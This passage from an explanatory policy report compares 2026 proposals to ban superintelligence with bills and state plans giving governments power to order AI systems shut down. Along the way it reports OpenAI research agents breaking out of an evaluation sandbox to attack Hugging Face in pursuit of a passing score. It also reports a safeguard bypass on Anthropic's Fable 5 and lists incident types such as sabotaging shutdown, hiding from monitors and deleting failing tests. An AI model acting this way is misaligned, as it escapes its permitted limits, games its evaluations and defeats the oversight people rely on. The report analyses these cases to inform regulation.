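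Another objection is that China or another rival would keep developing superintelligence. A supporter of the ban replies, in a commentary for the British defence think tank RUSI, that no state has an interest in a technology that nobody can control. That is true for any government that believes superintelligence can't be controlled, but one that expects to control it will see a decisive advantage in building it.

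Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their treaty would mean forgoing useful AI, ending the American lead, exposing some secrets to inspectors and imposing costs on industry and financial markets. It could also help authoritarian governments, because it would centralise AI equipment and track researchers. They respond that on the current path between one and ten people might end up controlling a superintelligence, which would concentrate power far more.

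### Why a slowdown would not be enough

The slower pace that industry leaders have called for would help if researchers used the extra time to make progress on alignment, so Miotti goes too far in objecting that it would do nothing about the threat of extinction. The MIRI researchers accept that even a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially, but they doubt that five years would be enough and want an agreement that could last for decades.

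They also think a slowdown by some countries would gain little time. They estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up about six months into an American pause. If the United States and China both stopped but did not restrain anyone else, another country would probably catch up within a couple of years. Meanwhile, more chips would spread around the world, and governments might build secret facilities. Miotti and Wasil do not trust companies to restrain themselves voluntarily. The companies' safety policies in 2023 let them abandon restraint if a rival seemed reckless.

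The underlying disagreement is about when to stop. Supporters of a slowdown expect people to recognise the dangerous point as they approach it, while supporters of a ban expect people to miss it and say that governments would then have a much harder task. To stop a training run, governments need to control a few large data centres, but once a dangerous model exists they must also control every machine that could run it.

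### MAGIC and its kill switch

Miotti and Wasil proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC) to the governments that attended Britain's AI Safety Summit in November 2023. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that performs at a human level across all intellectual tasks. MAGIC would bring security-cleared researchers from its member states into a closed facility with an isolated computer network. It would be the only organisation in the world allowed to develop AI using more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP), a cap it would revise as techniques improved.

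Miotti and Wasil also propose a limit below the cap, the danger threshold, but give no figure for it. A company could train a model between the two limits only if it first convinced a national regulator, certified by MAGIC, that the risk of extinction was acceptably low. Miotti and Wasil call this "gating critical experiments". The company might have to show that it understands how the model reaches its conclusions, that the model cannot deceive people on its own initiative, and that an attacker would need more than $100,000 to break the model's safeguards. They admit that AI experts do not know how to prove a system safe. A strict regulator would therefore have to refuse every application for now, and the ban would in practice begin at the danger threshold.

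The proposed emergency system consists of detection, alarms and a "kill switch". Developers would register every project above a certain size with the government. A small team of officials would watch for danger and keep a direct line to the executives and researchers at each company. If the risk rose above a preset level, officials would tell the company, or the firm that rents it computing power, to stop the training run or withdraw the model. They would rehearse this every few months. In one suggested drill, officials imagine that users have found a way to carry out dangerous cyberattacks with ChatGPT, and OpenAI takes the service offline for a few minutes.

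This system would set a threshold for a shutdown in advance. OpenAI had no such threshold in June 2026. Officials with one might have stopped the test, but only if someone had passed the alert on to them. The switch would also work only if companies and data centre operators obeyed orders.

Companies would have to give up frontier development outside MAGIC, prove the safety of their larger models and take part in the drills. Chip makers would lose customers in non-member countries, because members would restrict exports there, and might eventually have to build monitoring into their products. One leading state would begin with a national cap and its own kill switch, then draft a treaty for others to sign. Members would offer technical expertise to countries that joined and sanction those that refused. Miotti and Wasil hoped that most of the major AI powers would sign within a year of the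 summit, but no such treaty followed.

### The MIRI draft treaty

Scher and colleagues would put the United States and China in charge, as the first members of an Executive Council that sets policy, adopts the budget, appoints a director-general and approves inspections of suspected sites. The council would act only by consensus, and either member could veto the decisions of the technical body that runs the treaty day to day. The researchers say this reflects where power over AI lies, and they expect other states to join the council later. Under these rules, each country could apparently block an inspection of its own sites, although the two would keep watching each other with satellites and spies.

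The treaty would ban any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. Developers would need approval for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, and would have to work under monitoring and use only training methods from an approved list. Smaller runs would need no permission. A separate limit of 10²³ FLOP would apply to further training of existing models, since a company might otherwise keep improving an old model instead of building a new one. The treaty would presume that anyone who broke these limits without permission was trying to build superintelligence, so nobody would have to prove intent.

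To enforce the limits, member states would locate the world's AI chips and track new ones as they left the factory. Anyone with more computing power than 16 H100s (Nvidia chips widely used for AI) would have to keep their chips in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At full speed they perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, so they would need two years to reach 10²⁴ operations, and longer in practice. But they would pass 10²² in about a week, so the limit on cluster size would help much more with enforcing the ban than with enforcing the approval rule for medium-sized runs.

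Inspectors would at first need constant physical access to the monitored chips to check whether a company was running an existing model, which the treaty would allow, or training a new one. Chip makers would have to account for what they produced, and neither they nor the makers of chip-manufacturing equipment could supply countries outside the treaty.

The most contentious part of the treaty is a requirement that member states ban research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or makes the treaty harder to verify. Scher and colleagues say that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they see no alternative, because better algorithms let developers build more capable models with the same computing power. They say only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for the banned research, so governments could interview them, encourage whistleblowers and gather intelligence.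 Work on specific applications such as self-driving cars could continue, but the boundary would be hard to draw, since a better way to train a driving model may also help to train a general one.

Members would first use diplomacy and economic sanctions against a state or group that was working towards superintelligence. If those failed, they could use other means to "disrupt, slow, or impede" the project. That wording is broad enough to cover sabotage or military force, even against a country that had never joined. A government that doubts the danger would probably regard this as aggression, but those who accept the danger would see a treaty that tolerated holdouts as useless.

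The MIRI draft relies much less than MAGIC on an emergency switch. It is meant to stop developers before they train a dangerous model, and Scher and colleagues warn that controls on running models would have to be more invasive. They suggest starting with transparency and trust-building measures, then adding restrictions as political support grows. Governments could lift the restrictions once alignment researchers had a record of success over several years, experts agreed on which methods work, and developers had strong protections against misuse. Scher and colleagues call their numerical limits guesses. In 2025 they thought the treaty would work if governments adopted it immediately, but they saw no political will to do so.

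### A pause that depends on an audit

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews earlier proposals and sets out a treaty under which development continues unless auditors find a reason to stop it. Government AI safety institutes would set a compute threshold and revise it over time. The institutes would examine every model above the threshold at intervals during development, with access to its inner workings as well as its answers. Accredited private auditors could check the developer's security and management. If the institutes found an unacceptable risk from loss of control, malfunction or misuse, member governments would have to ensure that development paused.

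Companies that rent out computing power would have to identify their customers and report how much each one used. Chip makers would report their sales and might later have to fit chips with hardware that tracks them and their activity. States would inspect data centres and enforce pauses, ideally on military projects as well as civilian ones. The treaty has no exemption for an international laboratory, so a body like MAGIC would have to pass the same audits as any company.

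States would give up much less under this plan than under an immediate halt, which might make it easier for them to accept. But the plan relies heavily on audits, and Scholefield and colleagues quote the British institute's warning that its tests cannot certify a system as safe. They want the institutes to be convinced that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk, yet they provide for a pause when the institutes determine that it does. Many audits might establish neither. If development continued after an inconclusive audit, the treaty would work much like the inspectorates that Miotti and the MIRI researchers consider inadequate. Stopping development instead would bring the treaty close to the ban that Scholefield and colleagues were trying to avoid.

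The institutes would also need much larger budgets. The American institute receives about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of the British institute's budget, according to the Associated Press, although most of the leading AI companies are American.

### What the thresholds would forbid

Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI models, estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train GPT-4, released in March 2023. That is 20 times the cap in both the MAGIC plan and the MIRI draft. The table compares this estimate with the main thresholds. Some rules would ban training above the threshold, while others impose only duties such as reporting.

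| Threshold (FLOP) | Rule | GPT-4's training compute relative to it |
|---|---|---|
| 10²¹ | Regulation in a separate treaty draft by Miotti and Wasil | 20,000 times |
| 10²² | Approval and monitoring in the MIRI draft | 2,000 times |
| 10²⁴ | Ban in the MIRI draft, and outside MAGIC in Miotti and Wasil's plan | 20 times |
| 10²⁵ | Extra duties under the EU's AI Act | 2 times |
| 10²⁶ | Reporting under President Biden's 2023 order | One fifth |

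The two bans would therefore stop companies from training new models on the scale of a leading model from 2023, as well as some much cheaper ones. Scher and colleagues put the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 at about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120B at about 5 × 10²⁴, both above the cap. Under the MIRI draft, people could keep using existing models but could not train successors of the same size.

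Companies have trained many models above 10²⁴ FLOP without causing a catastrophe, so the cap may look far too low. The MIRI researchers answer that nobody knows at what scale the danger begins, and that better training methods will make future models trained at the cap more capable than past ones. A higher cap would restrict AI development less at first but leave a smaller margin for error. The choice of cap depends on how likely someone thinks a catastrophe is, and measurements of current models cannot establish that likelihood.

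### From a public statement to two bills

In October 2025 campaigners published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and strong public support. Tens of thousands of people signed it, including Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump; Susan Rice, a former national security adviser to President Obama; and Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff. The statement proposed no compute limits, inspectors or penalties, which made it easier for people with such different politics to agree.

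Miotti's group, ControlAI, drafted Alex Sobel's bill in the British Parliament. The bill defines superintelligence by its effects, as an AI system that could seriously damage Britain's security because it can displace, evade or disable the human authorities, according to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026). This avoids having to measure intelligence, but nobody can test a system that does not yet exist. Much would therefore depend on the bill's controls on "precursors", the resources that a developer could use to build such a system. The bill would also commit Britain to seeking an international ban.

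Sobel belongs to a group of more than 125 parliamentarians who regard superintelligence as a threat to national security. Stan's *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (2026) reported that more than 70 MPs and peers asked Burnham to support the bill, but the government said it was not the right approach. Figueiredo's *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reported that the government was considering narrower measures against national security risks. Parliament scheduled the second reading, the first main debate on a bill, for 13 November. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* predicted that the bill would make little further progress, because such bills rarely become law without government support. By the end of that month Burnham was warning, much as the campaigners do, of AI that improves itself beyond human control,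 but he asked other countries for guardrails rather than a ban.

In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026 and narrowed its main definition before introducing it on 23 September. Their first summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covered AI that could "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, which might have included models already on sale. The later version covers AI that exceeds human performance across most domains, according to the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*. Both versions also cover any system capable of disempowering humanity.

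The bill's ban would be permanent, whereas the October statement and the MIRI draft allow the prohibition to be lifted. A separate, temporary pause would apply to systems trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, half of Epoch AI's estimate of the training compute for GPT-4, until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had set up safety reviews. The department would monitor frontier models, supervise the removal of dangerous abilities and oversee the destruction of any superintelligence. This would give it a form of shutdown authority, though the bill's main purpose is to prevent superintelligence from being built.

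The bill would also prohibit owning or funding a superintelligence, and it would cover systems that show warning signs of one, according to HK01's *美國民主黨擬推法案永久禁超級AI 違規比照核武級可囚20年*. These signs include evading a shutdown command, carrying out unauthorised cyberattacks and improving itself. The research model behind most of the attack on Hugging Face might already meet that description. A company that broke the law could lose its assets and its right to operate, and individuals could face up to 20 years in prison. The bill would also make it US policy to seek international agreements and use export controls against superintelligence elsewhere.

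Several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill, including a safety researcher at OpenAI and an engineer at Google DeepMind, but it was unlikely to pass a Republican Congress, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Democrats then won both chambers on 3 November. The next day Yassamin Ansari, one of the bill's backers in the House, urged her party to make a pause, regulation and the ban its first business in the new Congress. The Senate and House versions, S. 5493 and H.R. 10538, were still in committee that month, according to Landes's *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban as Democrats Prepare to Take Control*. Bills lapse when a Congress ends, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce both in January 2027. Even if the new Congress passes them, Trump, who has dismissed the need for international guardrails,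 can veto them.

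## The case for national powers to order an AI system shut down

A government can regulate companies on its own territory without a treaty. Governments already order carmakers to recall cars and airlines to ground aircraft, and supporters of a national kill switch want a similar power over frontier AI. Their proposal is much less restrictive than a ban on superintelligence. Developers could keep training larger models as long as they were able to shut them down, and an official could order them to do so in an emergency.

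### What one country's law can reach

Much of the argument depends on where the companies are based. The Governor of California (2026) counts 33 of the world's top 50 private AI companies in that state. This figure is limited evidence about frontier developers, since most AI companies do not build frontier models, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all have their headquarters there. An American law could bind these companies wherever their computers were. If OpenAI's engineers in San Francisco can stop a model running in a Norwegian data centre, Congress does not need a treaty with Norway to require them to do so.

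People abroad would benefit too. Kenya has little power over OpenAI, but if the company's AI agents attacked a Kenyan bank, a shutdown in San Francisco would end the attack. But American officials would make the decision, and they might act more slowly when the victims were foreign.

Competition is also less of a problem for shutdown powers than for rules on testing. Maintaining an off switch takes little time compared with testing, and the larger burden comes only when someone uses it.

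A national law is weakest against systems that companies under its jurisdiction do not control, such as a Chinese developer's models or downloaded copies of an open-weight model. Campaigners who fear superintelligence therefore see it as only a first step. In a statement published with *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), Connor Leahy, who runs ControlAI in the United States, welcomed the American bill but said that more work was needed on the risk of human extinction.

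The American government has already caused one shutdown, using a law written for another purpose. In June 2026 the Commerce Department placed export controls on two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic said the government had heard of a method, found by Amazon researchers, for getting round Fable 5's safeguards and using the model to find and exploit software vulnerabilities. The controls applied only to foreign nationals. But Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill*. The department lifted the controls later that month. The episode shows that one government can take a frontier model off the market without anyone else's agreement. It is also a good argument for a law written for shutdowns, because export controls aimed at foreign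 users led to American users losing access as well.

### Who the AI Kill Switch Act covers

Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) in the House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. The details below come from the copy on Lieu's website, dated 13 July (U.S. House of Representatives, *AI Kill Switch Act*, 2026). The Secretary of Homeland Security would run the scheme through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend American computer networks.

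The bill applies to AI systems developed using more than $100 million of computing power at current American cloud prices. If an H100 chip rents for $2 an hour, $100 million buys 50 million chip-hours. At 40 per cent of full speed, that is about 7 × 10²⁵ operations, more than three times Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. The bill would therefore not cover many models that the MIRI draft treaty would forbid. Because the threshold is based on market prices, the amount of computation needed to reach it would also rise as computing became cheaper.

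A company must meet three further conditions: it operates such a system, or a product that contains one; it offers the technology to others through a hosted service or a similar connection; and, together with its affiliates, it earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year. The bill exempts anyone who operates or supplies a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use.

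If "technology" in the revenue condition means a single model, a company could release its most powerful model in March and have no obligations for it until the following January, because the model earned nothing in the year before its release. If the word means all of a company's AI systems together, the law would cover the largest developers immediately. Under either reading, the law would not cover a laboratory with no product, however capable its models. It might also not cover a developer that only publishes weights for download, because the bill refers to interfaces and hosted services.

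The Secretary could close these gaps by updating both definitions, which the department would have to do by rule within 90 days of the bill becoming law and every year afterwards. It would consider the burden on small businesses, the systems' capabilities in areas such as cybersecurity and biological weapons, and how developers release their weights. Much of the law's reach would therefore depend on officials, who could narrow it as well as extend it.

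### What companies would have to be able to do

The Secretary would have to make rules requiring each company to keep the technical ability to stop inference, cut off users' access, suspend a particular account or pattern of use that poses a risk, and shut the system down. The bill does not define a shutdown or explain how it differs from stopping inference, and it does not mention training.

Jack Clark of Anthropic has said that most major laboratories can already shut down their systems. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, a campaign group, replies in effect that no law guarantees it. The bill would create the duty but do little to test whether a company could perform it. Inspectors would have to check that a company had carried out an emergency order, and the department could open an investigation at any time, but the bill requires no drills, whereas Andrea Miotti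 and Akash Wasil wanted one every few months. The bill also forgives a violation caused by a technical defect if the company corrects the defect within 30 days of discovering it. A company whose switch failed in an emergency might therefore face no penalty if it repaired the switch in that time.

A full shutdown is often more than a danger requires, so the bill would have the Secretary consider a "graduated deployment-corrections framework", a set of measures that a company can match to the severity and immediacy of a risk. The company could slow the model's answers, limit who may use it, reduce its computing power or disable one capability. It could also move customers to a backup or an earlier version, suspend the system or shut it down. Suppose a model handles a hospital's bookings and writes software, and criminals find a way to make it write attack code. The developer could disable the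 model's programming functions without interrupting the bookings.

The term echoes the title of a 2023 paper, *Deployment Corrections*, by Joe O'Brien, Shaun Ee and Zoe Williams, though the bill does not cite it. The paper deals with models that prove dangerous after release, and takes its method from incident response in cybersecurity, where staff prepare their measures before an attack. It advises developers to keep control over access to their models, build teams that could restrict a model in an emergency, and agree with customers beforehand that they might do so. It leaves out open-weight models, which developers cannot recall. The bill adds an official who can give the order, and keeps the paper's focus on models in public use, which is a weakness.

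Lieu's office says that the bill would "authorize and establish" a graduated framework, but the text only requires the Secretary to consider one. The Secretary would also have to consider whether a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure. The department would have 90 days to issue the binding rules, and CISA would have 180 days to publish voluntary standards for shutting a system down.

### When the Secretary could give an order

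The Secretary could issue an emergency order after a "covered incident". The bill lists four kinds:

- sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut a system down;
- conduct that the developer or operator did not intend and that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage;
- a system's concealment of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
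- a loss-of-control scenario, in which a system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

Only the second kind requires any harm. The fourth is very broad. If a customer asks an agent to repair a program and the agent deletes the tests that the program keeps failing, it has arguably pursued an unintended goal. Companies would have to report each incident within 15 days of becoming aware of it, so on a literal reading CISA would receive a great many trivial reports. To prevent an overreaction, the bill requires any order to suit the nature and immediacy of the incident.

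Before giving an order, the Secretary would have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, but would not need their consent. The company would have to carry out the order, preserve the model's weights and operating records, notify its users as far as practicable, and confirm to the department that it had complied. The Secretary would report to Congress on the incident and the measures ordered.

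The company would have two days to petition the Secretary to reconsider, and the order would stay in force meanwhile. The Secretary would then have five days to answer, and silence would count as a refusal. The system could be off for a week before the company had an answer. The company could also take the case to the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days, but the bill sets no deadline for the court to rule and no date on which an order lapses.

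Fines could reach $2 million a day for most violations and, after notice and a hearing, $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions. A company that only just met the revenue test would earn about $1.4 million a day from its system, so defying the department would soon ruin it. A much larger company might afford the fines for a while, but the department could also ask the Attorney General to take it to court.

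The Secretary could use the emergency power only after determining that an incident "has occurred". An incident need not involve damage, so if a model hid its activity from a monitoring tool, the Secretary could act before anyone was hurt. But evidence that a model might soon do something dangerous would not be enough. The graduated measures could start earlier, on evidence of a credible risk, although at that stage the company itself would decide whether to apply them.

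Lieu's office says the bill addresses the problems behind both the Hugging Face attack and the June action against Anthropic's models. But unless other facts emerge, the Secretary could not have used the emergency power against Fable 5 in June. Anthropic says researchers had found a way round a safeguard. Nobody had reported deaths, large losses or a model that hid from its monitors.

### Whether the Act would have covered the Hugging Face attack

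The draft is dated 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July and OpenAI admitted its part on 21 July, so the drafters are unlikely to have had the attack in mind. Two of their choices also make it doubtful that the law would have applied to it.

The first is an exclusion for tests. An occurrence counts as a covered incident only if it happens "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". The bill defines red-teaming as structured testing, in a controlled environment, that simulates real-world conditions and uses adversarial methods to find a system's flaws. The exclusion is sensible in itself. Researchers regularly provoke a model into lying or resisting shutdown to learn whether it can, and if each of these results could lead to an emergency order, companies would have a reason to run fewer tests.

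OpenAI could argue that its agents were still being tested when they broke into Hugging Face. According to Roll Call, the company said that the incident "occurred during an internal evaluation". The evaluation had not ended, and the agents were still trying to earn a passing score. The bill does not define "other structured testing", so a court might decide that the term covers a test whose environment was no longer controlled.

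The department could reply that the test was limited to OpenAI's sandbox, which did not include Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI had not designed the attack, obtained Hugging Face's consent or known that the attack was under way. The definition of red-teaming also supports the department, because an agent on the public internet is no longer in a controlled environment. This is the better reading, because it protects honest testing without also protecting break-ins to other people's computers. But a company facing $20 million a day would have a strong incentive to argue for the opposite reading in court. Congress could avoid the dispute by adding that the exclusion ends once a system acts outside the environment prepared for the test.

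The second difficulty is that the Act may not cover the research model behind most of the attack, which OpenAI did not intend to release. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reads the Act as covering only systems offered to third parties, which would leave that model out. The text allows a wider interpretation, because it makes the offer to third parties a condition for the company, while its definition of the technology mentions only the cost of computing. If OpenAI qualified because of its commercial models, the Act might also cover its other expensive systems. But the revenue condition refers to "such technology", which suggests the drafters had one product in mind throughout. The Act would more clearly cover GPT-5.6 Sol, which ran some of the agents, if OpenAI was already selling it and it met the revenue condition.

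If the department won both arguments, the attack would most naturally count as a loss-of-control scenario, because the agents pursued a goal that OpenAI had not set. The Secretary could still hardly have stopped it, because an order has to name a company and nobody knew whose agents they were until 20 July, a week after the attack ended. An order that day might have sped up the nine-day clean-up and would have required OpenAI to preserve the evidence.

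The reporting rule might have done slightly more good. OpenAI's monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, after agents had gained administrator rights over the company's software store. If that was a covered incident and the company was aware of it from that day, its report would have been due by 12 July, the second day of the attack. A department that received the report that day would have had little time to read it.

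### The bill's prospects and its rivals in Congress

H.R. 9917 was still in the House Homeland Security Committee on 26 November, according to Broadband Breakfast. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends on 3 January 2027. If it has to be reintroduced in the new Congress, it will have a powerful sponsor, because House Democrats elected Lieu chair of their caucus on 18 November, making him their fourth-ranking leader. His office cites a poll by the AI Policy Institute in which 86 per cent of voters supported a guaranteed shutdown capability. But people are likely to say yes when asked about a guaranteed off switch, and the question does not measure support for giving that power to the Department of Homeland Security.

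A second bill in the House, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), would let the government act sooner, without waiting for an incident. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it in July. According to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), it would allow the Secretary of Commerce to suspend or restrict a company's AI development if the company's actions posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". The power would therefore cover the development stage, where the July attack began. But officials would have to judge a danger before it materialised, and a catastrophe is a much higher bar than an unintended goal. The attack on Hugging Face might not have met that bar, since the agents copied four code repositories and were mainly trying to cheat on a test.

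The FRONTIER Act would also prevent states from placing new obligations on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Lieu opposes a federal standard that states may not exceed. On 19 November Trahan released an outline under which states could keep laws that protect people better than the federal one, but no revised text has followed.

Two Republicans, one in each chamber of Congress, have introduced bills called the AI Emergency Button Act. The Senate bill, sponsored by John Kennedy of Louisiana, would require anyone who sells an advanced model in the United States to build in a kill switch, but would let the company decide whether to use it. Kennedy says in RedState's *Senate Bill to Stop an AI 'Terminator' Throttled* (2026) that the bill "doesn't put government in charge in any way". It would therefore require a shutdown capability without creating a shutdown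 authority. It could reach further than Lieu's bill in one respect, because a rule about sales in the United States would also apply to a Chinese company with American customers.

On 16 September Kennedy asked the Senate to pass his bill by unanimous consent, which any single senator can block, and Rand Paul of Kentucky did. Paul asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions, according to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026), and proposed a bipartisan committee to study superintelligence instead. Kennedy refused because he expected another study to cause more delay. He told Fox News Digital that his party had no appetite for regulating AI. Paul's question is fair to ask of any bill without a clear threshold. Lieu's bill partly addresses it with its tests of cost and revenue, though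 prescription software that ran on a covered model would still stop if the model did.

Tom Kean Jr. of New Jersey introduced the House bill on 24 September, eight days after the Senate had blocked Kennedy's. ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* treats the two as separate measures. Kennedy's bill leaves the shutdown decision with companies, but it is unclear whether Kean's does. His public statement, that humans must remain in control of complex AI systems, is consistent with either a company or a government controlling the switch. Neither bill has become law.

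### From California's veto to its expert panel

California's legislature passed a kill switch requirement two years before Lieu wrote his. Senate Bill 1047 would have required developers of certain powerful models to keep the ability to "promptly enact a full shutdown", as CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* paraphrases it. Like Kennedy's bill, this clause concerned the ability to shut a model down. The bill's definition of a full shutdown covered training as well as operation, whereas Lieu's bill does not mention training. Other parts of SB 1047 would have required outside safety audits and clarified developers' legal liability.

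OpenAI, Google, Meta and Hugging Face all publicly criticised SB 1047, according to Jackson (2025) in *California Needs AI Law to Protect from 'Irreversible Harms'*. Opponents called some of its requirements technically infeasible. Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, calling it well-intentioned but not the "best approach to protecting the public", according to TIME's *California AI Policy Report Warns of 'Irreversible Harms'*. He then appointed a working group, whose June 2025 report did not mention a kill switch.

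The state settled for a transparency law, Senate Bill 53, which Newsom signed in 2025. It requires large developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents. But CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) points out that developers have to report only incidents that involve death, injury or an actual catastrophe. Most of the attacks of 2026 did not meet that threshold, which is one reason Newsom returned to the subject in September.

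He made the new recommendations public on 18 November. California's Government Operations Agency had prepared them with the state's emergency services office and four outside experts. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) lists the four as Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House science office; Gillian Hadfield, who studies AI alignment and regulation at Johns Hopkins; Rob Reich, a Stanford professor who has advised the US AI Safety Institute; and Jason Goldman, a former White House chief digital officer.

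The report *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond* proposes that developers of large systems be required to demonstrate that they can shut their models down. State officials could order a developer to halt a model if strong evidence showed that a catastrophe was imminent or that people might well lose control of the system, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. Officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removed the threat and withdraw the order once the immediate danger had passed. The order would take effect at once, but the developer could challenge it and ask a court for a temporary injunction. After every order, the emergency services office would investigate and update its safety guidance.

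Unlike the power in Lieu's bill, this one could be used to prevent an incident as well as to respond to one. The requirement to end the order is a useful safeguard that the federal text lacks. It is unclear whether officials could act before a company had refused to contain its own system. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* describes the power as one for cases of refusal, but UA.News mentions no such condition. If officials had to wait for a refusal, a company could delay them by repeatedly promising to deal with the problem.

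The panel's other recommendations would help officials learn of a danger in time. Licensed auditors would examine models throughout training, development and deployment, and give state regulators their unredacted findings. The state might assign auditors to companies, because an auditor that depends on a developer for its next contract has a reason to be lenient. Rif Saurous of METR told a state senate hearing that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the laboratories. Companies would have 48 hours, instead of 15 days, to report a critical incident.

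These rules would have suited the events of the summer better than the federal bill. Standards that apply throughout development would cover a research model in an internal test. A report due within 48 hours of the 27 June alert would have arrived by 29 June, ten days before the agents reached the internet. But OpenAI's staff thought the run didn't need to be stopped, and they might not have reported it. The panel's proposal would have helped only if the state had defined such incidents clearly enough to require a report, or if an auditor had seen the alert and disagreed with the staff.

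The panel also wants the state to be able to limit recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs its own successor without human input. Developers would have to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI research. Such a limit would go well beyond an emergency switch and bring California closer to the position of campaigners who want to stop superintelligence.

The recommendations have no legal force, so California cannot yet order an emergency shutdown under them. Legislators can introduce bills when they return to Sacramento on 7 December. Xavier Becerra, who becomes governor in January, has promised to move quickly to put "real shutdown authority into law". Anthropic welcomed the report's attention to independent evaluation, but the statement that Jefferson Public Radio quotes does not endorse the shutdown power. Newsom has asked Congress to adopt the framework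 or treat it as a minimum that states may exceed, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). The FRONTIER Act in its original form could block California's rules on audits and reporting. Emergency shutdown is not among the three subjects the Act would bar states from regulating, so that power might survive. Officials would then depend on federal rules for the information they needed to use it.

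### The British amendment

In Britain, the Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones proposed adding a shutdown power to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, Fadilpašić reported in early September. His amendment would create a "democratically accountable" way to halt a runaway system before it could compromise critical national infrastructure. He described the power as a last resort. Like the Californian proposal, it is meant to work before the damage is done, but it is narrower because it would protect particular services, such as the power grid, rather than protect the public from every kind of catastrophe.

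The argument from location is weaker in Britain. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, but OpenAI and Anthropic are American companies, and many of the computers that run their models are abroad. A British minister could order a data centre in Britain to stop running a model, or order a company to cut off its British users. If an agent on an American server were attacking a British power station, those orders might not stop it, and the minister would have to block its connections or ask the American government to intervene.

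The bill was still going through Parliament when Clement-Jones made his proposal. By 14 September the government had rejected calls for a kill switch. The amendment is therefore unlikely to become law, because a government with a Commons majority can usually remove the Lords' changes.

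## The case against new regulators and mandatory shutdown powers

Opponents of a shutdown law doubt that officials would make better decisions in an emergency than the companies that build the models. They doubt even more that a permanent regulator would help. They expect new rules to slow useful work, protect the largest companies and leave the public little safer. Adam Thierer, a senior fellow at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, has made similar arguments for years. He criticised the AI Kill Switch Act soon after its introduction in July 2026.

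### Slower innovation and protected incumbents

Thierer favours what he calls "permissionless innovation". R Street Institute's *The high price of regulating AI* summarises his view that people should be free to experiment with a technology unless it poses a concrete, near-term threat, and that targeted laws should deal with specific abuses. In testimony to Congress, he asked for a national framework built on the one that both parties supported for the internet in the 1990s.

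Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*, for which Thierer gave an interview, uses commercial drones as a cautionary example. The United States required years of approvals and paperwork, while China was more permissive and came to dominate the market. Thierer adds that drones deliver blood to remote villages in Africa, which American law forbids at home. The example is strongest as an argument against licensing, because a licence makes a company wait. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, a developer could release a model as soon as it was ready, as long as the developer could switch it off.

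Compliance also costs a small company proportionately more than a large one. If a shutdown law cost every developer $5 million a year in staff and lawyers, a company with revenue of $50 billion would spend 0.01 per cent of it, and one with revenue of $500 million would spend 1 per cent. Legislators try to avoid this by exempting smaller firms. California's SB 53 and New York's similar RAISE Act apply some provisions only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. But startups dispute that these exemptions spare them the cost, according to Lawfare. A small firm that builds its product on a large developer's model would certainly suffer if an official ordered that model shut down.

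Critics therefore suspect that large companies asking for regulation want protection from competitors. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) acknowledges that Anthropic's support for regulation has brought accusations of regulatory capture, which means bending the rules to suit the companies they govern. But OpenAI, Google and Meta all criticised California's 2024 bill with the kill switch clause, which suggests they did not expect it to protect them.

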